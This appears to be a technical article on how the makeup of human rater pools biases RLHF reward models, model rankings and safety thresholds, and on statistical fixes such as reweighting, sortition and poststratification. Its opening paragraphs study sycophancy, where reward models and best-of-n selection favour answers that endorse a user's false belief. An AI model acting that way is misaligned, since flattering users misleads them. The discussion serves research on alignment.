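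For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the starting model shows the behaviour. This factor is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model is already confident, but this holds only for gentle training. Under strong training, with $\beta = 0.1$, a behaviour that starts at 1% and has a reward advantage of 0.41 points ends at 37%.

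Their main concern is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They trace it to the raters by taking all pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake, converting the agreeing answer's win rate in each pair into log-odds, and averaging. When Bradley-Terry scores can fit the raters' choices exactly, the reward model favours agreement on average if and only if the mean log-odds is positive. The mean can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine of ten pairs but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the tenth pair's log-odds outweighs the other nine combined. When raters differ and no scores fit exactly, the bias still carries over to the reward model if it is large enough relative to the misfit.

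This number can depend on who the raters are. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. They therefore expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, though they haven't tested this. Even a representative pool would not help if the misconception were common in the population.

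In their experiments, they took questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. This is good evidence that selecting for high reward amplifies bias in the reward model, but the experiments didn't vary the raters, so they don't show how much of the bias came from who the raters were.

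Keeping the best of several samples uses only the order of the scores. In the frank-or-cautious example, a model that keeps the best of six samples would answer frankly only when all six were frank, about 2% of the time. This would be true even if the pool had preferred the cautious answer only slightly.

### Who the raters are

Developers have published incomplete information about their raters. OpenAI surveyed the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the American crowdworkers who tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers and whose work also supplied data for its harmlessness reward models. *LaMDA* (2022) gives demographic figures for the Americans who judged the safety of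 a Google chatbot, and *STAR* (2024) does so for the US residents who attacked and rated models for Google DeepMind.

| Raters | Under 35 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | 74% | 0% |
| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | 25% | 2% |
| *LaMDA* safety raters | about 45% | about 4% |
| *STAR* | 51% | 1% |

People aged 65 or over make up roughly a fifth of American adults but are underrepresented in all four pools. The pools otherwise differ a good deal and are several years old, so they may not resemble those developers use today.

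Education is skewed too, with 66% of the crowdworkers who answered Anthropic's survey holding at least a college degree, compared with 33% in the census figures the company used. Only 115 of the 324 workers answered, and the most active workers may not have been typical of those who did. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks. When workers are weighted by how much data they supplied, the 324 are statistically equivalent to at most about 77 equally active ones.

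Developers also select raters for qualities that demographic tables don't show, such as judgement. OpenAI preferred applicants who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Anthropic instead chose crowdworkers mainly for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Those workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Either method may change the mix of opinions in a pool without changing its mix of ages or nationalities.

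### PRISM: who gets to choose the model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to measure what difference the choice of raters makes in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the censuses of Britain and the United States. Each participant answered a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something they valued and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored the answers and continued with their favourite model. The pool was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

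The ranking of the 21 models depended on who scored them. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7b fell seven places among participants from Asia, Mistral-7b rose seven places among those from Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four among those from the United States. These are the largest shifts among many models and groups, so chance probably explains part of them. Even random samples of 100 participants disagreed considerably about the top ten.

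People also chose their own topics, which makes the cause of the differences harder to identify. For example, older participants talked more about elections and travel, and one model did well on controversial subjects and poorly on open-ended ones. A different pool therefore changes the questions as well as the judgements. But differences remained when people with different backgrounds asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

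In the most direct test, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a small group from the British or American sample, selected the model that group rated highest on average, and measured how well that model served everyone, including people left out of the decision. Their two measures of welfare were the average rating people gave the chosen model and how often they had rated it above the others in the opening round. Some of the deciding groups were random samples of 10 to 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

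Smaller random groups picked a worse model more often because of sampling noise. Groups drawn from one part of the population showed composition bias, tending to pick models that served people outside the group less well. In the American sample, the population was generally worse off when 100 men chose the model than when 100 people of both sexes did.

In one exception, groups of 100 white Americans picked models that served the whole population slightly better than those picked by 100 representative people, but served non-white people worse. Perhaps white participants' ratings varied less, and the lower noise outweighed the bias for the population as a whole. A developer who checked only the overall average would have concluded that the white-only group was the better one to ask.

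No choice of raters would have made one model suit everyone. People in the American sample chose from about four models, and the most popular model was a person's favourite at most 45% of the time.

### American and German raters

PRISM compares finished models, whereas Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers on five dimensions using a five-point scale, for 27,375 ratings in total. The prompts all concerned gender, and many of the answers were objectionable because they came from a model without safety training.

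| Group | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% lower for toxicity, 21% lower for stereotypical bias |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 28% higher for sensitivity, 27% higher for emotional awareness |
| Black raters | White raters | 58% higher for sensitivity, 44% higher for emotional awareness |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 41% lower for helpfulness |

The percentages are changes in odds, estimated by a regression on ordered ratings, and the corresponding changes in probability are smaller. If women had a 50% chance of rating an answer at or above some level of toxicity, 18% lower odds would give men a 45% chance. Odds that were 44% higher would turn a 50% chance into 59%.

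The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised it by 4.6. The choice of gender didn't significantly affect emotional awareness, and the choices of political group and race didn't significantly affect toxicity.

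Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers, but models trained on their ratings showed less of it. This may be because stricter raters penalise weak answers that lenient raters accept. It may also be because GPT-4o-mini scored the models. If its scores are closer to white liberals' judgements of emotional awareness, models trained on white liberals' ratings will score higher. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but those experts may not have been representative.

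These contrasts are also extreme, since real pools are rarely all men or all women. If the effect is proportional, cutting women's share from a half to a fifth would raise toxicity by only about one percentage point. How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Training on all ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 when they kept only the majority view. Some of that gap may arise because a majority vote leaves less data to train on, but it suggests that aggregation can matter as much as composition. The relative size of the two effects could be quite different with prompts on other subjects.

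### Choosing models, ranking them and setting limits

Companies also use people's judgements to decide which model to release or buy. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to talk to two unnamed models at once and choose between them. The study compared 28 models. On average, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

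Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older people in both countries. A company that tested these models only on young Americans would therefore have chosen a different one from a company that tested them on older Americans. Since the rater pools described earlier contain few older people, this is the kind of skew that one would expect to matter in practice. (Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruits participants for such studies and so has a commercial interest in the finding. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate, so a small difference in preference could move them several places.)

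Public leaderboards have less control over who votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that groups of voters on LMArena often disagree about which of two models is better. When they disagree, the models' ranking depends on the mix of voters, as in the frank-or-cautious example, so a change in who visits the site can alter the ranking even if neither model has changed.

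The choice of raters can also change what a model is allowed to say. Suppose a developer blocks any request whose average harm rating exceeds 50 out of 100. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, leaving out the less consistent raters shifted average ratings by over 13 points. An upward shift of that size would block every request that previously averaged between 37 and 50. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) reports that models for detecting offensive language did worse when their training labels came from unrepresentative raters, and that weighting could partly correct this.

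A mismatch between a model and a group can also have causes other than the rater pool. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that language models' judgements on content moderation were furthest from those of raters from sub-Saharan Africa, although these raters were the largest group in the data. The paper suggests that the bias may come from pretraining, in which case recruiting more raters would not be enough. That is plausible, but a group's size in a test dataset is weak evidence of what training on more of its labels would achieve.

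### When an unrepresentative pool does no harm

Composition bias disappears when the groups agree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two courses of action in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. The demographic groups favoured the action that showed a given trait at similar rates. A skewed pool would probably have given similar averages, though groups with the same average can still disagree about particular scenarios.

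A rater pool needs to match the population only on traits that affect raters' answers. Ali and colleagues found that gender predicted toxicity ratings but politics and ethnicity did not. A pool with too many liberals might therefore do little harm to toxicity ratings, but it could distort a model's emotional awareness.

A biased win rate may also leave the decision unchanged. If group A preferred the frank answer 80% of the time and group B 60%, the frank answer's win rate would be 70% in the population and 64% in the pool. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on either set of labels would make the model answer frankly more than 99% of the time. Strong policy training can therefore hide a bias that preserves the order of two answers, even though it magnifies a bias that reverses it.

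A representative pool is the wrong choice when raters are chosen for their expertise or only to apply the developer's own policy. Coyne points out that variety can still matter among raters who judge facts, because people may notice harms to their own group that others miss. This calls for a wide range of raters, but they don't have to match the population's proportions.

Coyne objects to developers misrepresenting how they collect ratings. A company that screens raters for agreement with its staff can't fairly present the results as the public's judgment, since that would shift responsibility for the model's behaviour onto people who never had a free say in it. Coyne recommends assigning different types of question to different raters. For a medical assistant, clinicians could check whether an answer is correct, while a representative sample of patients could judge how bluntly it should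 deliver bad news.

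## Correcting for an unrepresentative rater pool

Survey researchers seldom get a fair sample either. They correct for this by counting some people's answers more than others', and a developer can treat raters the same way. A rater's weight is their group's share of the target population, $s_g$, divided by its share of the pool, $q_g$:

$$w_g = \frac{s_g}{q_g}$$

In the frank-or-cautious example, group A makes up half the population but only a fifth of the pool, so each of its raters gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Group B's raters each get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This weighting raises the frank answer's win rate from 40% in the raw labels to 55%, which is its win rate in the population.

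This assumes that everyone labels equally many pairs. If a few people do most of the work, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did, the developer should also divide each rater's weight by the number of labels that rater gave. (The aggregation rules that need no group labels are no substitute for weights, because they take the pool's win rates as given.)

### The price of removing bias

Weighting makes an estimate noisier, because the result leans on a small number of labels. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a paper on Meta's software for weighting surveys, describe the usual measure of this cost, the effective sample size of the statistician Leslie Kish:

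$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 labels from the pool in the example, this gives 640. The weighted labels are about as precise as 640 labels from a pool with the right mix. If only 1% of raters belonged to group A, their weight would be 50, and the 1,000 labels would be worth about 40, since ten of them would determine half the result. (Kish's formula treats the labels of all groups as equally variable. Group A is the more united group here, so the 640 is really nearer 700.)

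Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how much the groups disagree. The table gives typical errors in the win rate, in percentage points, for 1,000 labels.

| Group A's share of the pool | Win rates in groups A and B | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% and 30% | 15 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 80% and 30% | 25 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 55% and 50% | 2.9 | 7.9 |

In the last row, the groups nearly agree, so the weights remove only a small bias and add a lot of noise. Sarig and colleagues advise leaving out traits unrelated to people's answers. Their software can also cap extreme weights, which reduces noise but leaves some bias.

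### Weights in the training loss

To train a reward model on weighted labels, the developer multiplies each label's loss by the weight of the rater who gave it:

$$L_w(r) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The same weights work in DPO. Fitting a linear reward is a logistic regression on the differences between answers' features, as Liu and colleagues explain, so standard regression software can apply the weights directly.

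Group $g$ supplies a share $q_g$ of the labels, each with weight $s_g/q_g$, so with unlimited data its average loss has a total weight of $s_g$, as it would in a representative sample. The weighted fit therefore converges to the scores that standard training would learn from the whole population, which rank answers by their Borda count in that population. Weighting removes composition bias but does not change aggregation bias. In the example, it moves the score gap from −0.41 to 0.20, while the average utility gap is 0.27. A policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ would then answer frankly 88% of the time instead of 2%. With 1,000 labels, the typical total error falls from 0.68 to about 0.10.

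### What the weights assume

The developer has to record the traits that matter. If groups A and B differ in religion but the developer knows only the raters' age and gender, which happen to be balanced, every weight is 1 and the 15-point bias remains.

A recorded trait can also be false. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied 11,114 people who took an online survey that anyone could join. One in ten said they had been to the International Space Station. Trap questions like this one flagged 18% of respondents overall, and the rate was 22 points higher among people who said they were Hispanic than among those who said they were white. Mercer attributes this gap to insincere respondents who claim, often falsely, to belong to certain groups. Giving a scarce group more weight then amplifies their answers. In our example, if more than a third of the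 raters who claimed to be in group A were clicking at random, the weighted win rate would fall below 50% and the developer would again choose the wrong answer.

Every group also needs raters in the pool, because weighting can't make up for a group that has none. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey of North America that reaches only the United States. No amount of information about the Americans will make them represent Canada. PRISM has the same gap for people who don't speak English.

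Finally, the raters from each group have to resemble the group's other members. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* polled 10 million Americans, got about 2.4 million replies, and predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won in a landslide. Weighting might have corrected for the many poorer voters missing from the magazine's lists. But according to research that Sarig and colleagues cite, the main cause of the error was that people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply, and weighting by income can't correct for that. Similarly, if the members of group A who take rating work prefer the frank answer only 60% of the time, the weighted win rate is 45%, however accurate the population figures are.

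This last assumption probably often fails for paid raters, because developers select them partly on their answers. For example, a contractor from an under-represented country who passed OpenAI's test of agreement with its researchers may be unusual among people from that country.

### Copying the scarce labels

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* tests a simple form of weighting, in which the developer copies labels from under-represented raters until the groups' proportions match the target population. In the frank-or-cautious example, each label from group A would appear four times and each label from group B once.

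The test uses 3,000 tweets, each labelled by 15 people for offensive language and hate speech. For each tweet, the researchers randomly picked the labels from 12 of the 15 people. They simulated a population in which half the people were less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive and half were more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on labels from four pools.

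| Pool | Labels per tweet from lenient raters | Labels per tweet from strict raters |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

For offensive language, the unbalanced pools gave worse calibration, meaning the model's predicted probabilities were further from the share of people who found a tweet offensive. This error grew as the two types of rater differed more in their judgments. PAIR reduced it to about the level of the representative pool. The F1 score, which measures only yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between pools, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed the problem.

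PAIR did not help with hate speech, which made up only 17% of labels, and the representative pool even did worst over much of the range. The paper attributes this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation, and a worked example suggests that the design matters a good deal. If 10% of the original annotators called a tweet hate speech and the simulation shifts raters by 20 points, the rate for lenient raters can only fall to 0%, while the rate for strict raters rises to 30%. The representative pool, half lenient and half strict, then averages 15%, while the unbalanced pool, with two lenient raters for each strict one, averages 10%. Models were scored against the original 10%, which favored the unbalanced pool. On tweets that split the annotators fairly evenly, where rates can't hit the 0% limit, PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech too.

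Copying a label adds no information. The 12 labels per tweet in the PAIR pool are worth about eight by Kish's formula.

### Weighting real preferences

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) is the closest test on preference data. Organisers of citizens' assemblies use sortition to pick members by lot while meeting quotas. Sana and colleagues set quotas for seven traits, including age, religion and education, to match American adults, and drew a panel of 145 from PRISM's raters. They trained one model by DPO on the panel's labels alone. For another, they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by $\pi_i$, the rater's chance of being picked in the lottery.

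These chances act like survey weights. If a panel of 100 needs 50 people from each group, and the pool has 200 from group A and 800 from group B, the chances are 25% and 6.25%, the same four-to-one ratio as 2.5 to 0.625. Writing $L_i$ for rater $i$'s average loss and $k$ for the size of the panel $S$, Sana and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i\in S} L_i\Big] = \frac1k\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

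so the weighted loss equals the panel's loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw.

GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions based on a list of 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had drawn up. The weighted model won 52% of comparisons against an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full pool without weighting, and the panel model won 62%.

This result does not establish that selecting a panel is better than weighting. The two methods have the same target on average, so a fairer mix of people can't explain the panel's lead. One possible cause is that the panel model was trained on each of its 5,737 pairs about ten times as often as the other models were on each of their 57,750. Sana and colleagues checked this by training the panel model for fewer steps, and the ranking of the models held. The lead could also be due to chance, because they drew only one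 panel. Training on several panels would show how much the result varies.

The two-point gain from weighting is small and hard to interpret. Unlike the unweighted model, the weighted model also counted every rater equally within their group, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with demographics. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The quotas allowed British raters to stand in for Americans of the same age and religion, and we can't use the weights to check whether that substitution was sound.

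### Many traits and few raters

Four age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 160 combinations, or cells. A pool of 1,000 raters has about six people per cell on average, and some cells will be empty. Raking avoids this problem by using only the population totals for each trait. It adjusts the raters' weights to match the population on gender, then age, then ethnicity, then education, and repeats these steps until all four match. However, a raked pool can still have too few older women even when its overall shares of women and older people are correct.

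Multilevel regression with poststratification keeps the cells but doesn't rely on each one's labels alone. It first fits a model that predicts people's choices from their traits and pulls the estimate for each small cell towards that prediction. It then averages the cell estimates $\hat p_c$ using each cell's share of the population:

$$\hat P = \sum_c s_c\,\hat p_c$$

Suppose three of the four older women without a degree prefer the frank answer, while the regression predicts 50% for people like them. With the same ratio of variances as in the earlier example of blending personal and pooled estimates, the cell's own labels get a weight of 4/14, and the estimate is 57% instead of the 75% those labels alone would give. The method can also estimate the preference of a cell with no raters, if raters elsewhere in the pool have each of its traits. It introduces some bias when a cell's preference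 differs from what its traits predict.

Political scientists use multilevel regression and poststratification to estimate opinion in single constituencies. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) cites Chris Hanretty's introduction to this use. Nobody seems to have published work applying the method to comparisons of language models' answers, but PRISM records enough about its raters for someone to try.

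### Dividing a labelling budget

A developer who hasn't yet collected the labels can recruit a better pool instead. If $n_g$ labels come from group $g$, and $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of a label within the group, the variance of the estimated population win rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) = \sum_g \frac{s_g^2\,\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

One more label from group $g$ reduces this by about $s_g^2\sigma_g^2/n_g^2$. If that figure were higher for one group than another, moving a label to the first group would help, so at the best division it is equal for all of them. This gives the rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

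$$n_g \propto s_g\,\sigma_g$$

Larger groups and groups with more internal disagreement should supply more labels. In the example the standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.46, so out of 1,000 labels group A should supply 466 and group B 534. This is hardly better than an even split, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer doesn't change much unless a group is nearly unanimous. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) applied the rule to sets of items instead of groups of people, and on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 it cut the mean squared error by only 3% and 7%. The standard deviations are unknown at the start, although *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes learning them as labels come in. Recruiting in proportion to the population is usually good enough.

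Differences in cost matter more. If a label from group $g$ costs $c_g$, the rule becomes $n_g \propto s_g\sigma_g/\sqrt{c_g}$. If group A's labels cost four times as much as group B's, the developer should get about 30% of the labels from group A and weight them up so that they count for half of the total.

A developer may also want to know what a small group thinks, for example to train a separate reward model for it. The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, for a group that makes up 5% of the population, when there are 1,000 labels in total and opinions are close to evenly split.

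| Labels from the small group | Error for the small group | Error for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Quadrupling the small group's labels halves the error in that group's estimate and barely reduces the accuracy of the population estimate, as long as the developer then weights the group back down to 5%. Pollsters do this routinely. For one survey, Pew Research Center (2026) selected every Asian American on its panel and adjusted the weights afterwards. In Coyne's terms, oversampling makes a pool diverse, meaning it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and the weights make the result representative.

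### Recruiting in practice

PRISM matched its British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. The samples were still somewhat skewed, and Kirk and colleagues partly corrected this afterwards. In other countries, they ran 33 separate national studies with quotas so that the countries with the most available workers wouldn't dominate.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also measure how much people disagree about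 the same answers.

Even a perfectly representative rater pool would still have produced labels that missed some preferences, because raters can choose only from the answers they are shown. The researchers also asked 21 language models everyday questions and sorted the answers by the values they expressed. When a model wrote four answers to a question, in 60% to 80% of cases none of them reflected traditional values, or none put security ahead of self-expression. A survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries found many who preferred such answers.

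As a remedy, they asked one model for four answers that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on such sets learned to favour a chosen value and beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time, while models trained on ordinary sets won close to 50% of the time. A language model supplied the labels, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the answers but provides little evidence about real raters.

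### Simulated raters for missing groups

When a group is hard to recruit, a developer might use a language model to simulate its members. Suppose the pool has no one from group A, so the simulation supplies all of that group's ratings. Half of any error in the group's simulated win rate then carries over to the overall estimate. The frank answer's true win rate in group A is 80%, and the developer still makes the right choice if the simulated rate is above 70%.

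The evidence gives little reason to expect that kind of accuracy. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models people's demographic profiles and had the models answer questions from an American survey and a 63-country survey. They compared the models with simple predictors fitted to real answers, such as a table of the most common answer among people with the same traits. No model beat the best of these predictors, and on the international survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The models also exaggerated the differences between groups by a factor of two to four. Among real Americans, politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in one model's answers it explained 67%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

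Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found the opposite error in *Necessary for What?*. They gave 14 models a profile of each person and eight of that person's earlier answers, and the models made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes, most of all for religion and ethnic origin. When the researchers paired people's answers with a stranger's profile, the group differences mostly followed the profile.

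The extra answers in the prompt may explain why the two studies disagree, though they also used different questions and measures. Either way, a developer can't fix the problem by shrinking or stretching simulated differences by a standard amount. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that each use needs its own validation, and *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) adds that the right demographic mix of simulated people is necessary but not sufficient. Wang and colleagues suggest an audit on questions that people have already answered, but this requires real answers from the group, which the developer lacks when the group is missing. Pew has built "digital twins" of its panellists, but a methods director there said in May 2026 that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated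 polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

Simulation is much safer when the developer can check it against a few real raters. Suppose simulated members of group A choose the frank answer 60% of the time. The developer then recruits 50 real members, who choose it 78% of the time, while simulations of those same 50 people choose it 61% of the time. The simulation is 17 points too low for these people, so the corrected estimate for the group is 77%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library for corrections of this kind. The small number of real raters limits the precision of the estimate. The simulation adds precision only if it predicts how individuals differ, and Chen and colleagues found no advantage there.

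### When the right mix still gives the wrong answer

Even with perfect rater weights, comparisons still give strong preferences too little influence. In the college-aid example, mentioning Pell Grants lowers utility by 1 point for four fifths of students and raises it by 5 points for the low-income fifth. If low-income students make up only 5% of the raters, the answer that mentions the grants wins 31% of comparisons. Correct weights raise this to 41%, so the answer still loses even though its average utility is higher. To make it win, the developer would have to count low-income students as 32% of the population.

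The records needed for weighting also let the developer estimate scores separately for each group and average them, as Shirali and colleagues recommend. Here, that would favour the right answer. But a gap of 5 points is hard to measure, because low-income students choose the other answer only 0.7% of the time. A sample of 100 of their labels has about an even chance of not including that choice at all, in which case the fitted gap has no upper limit.
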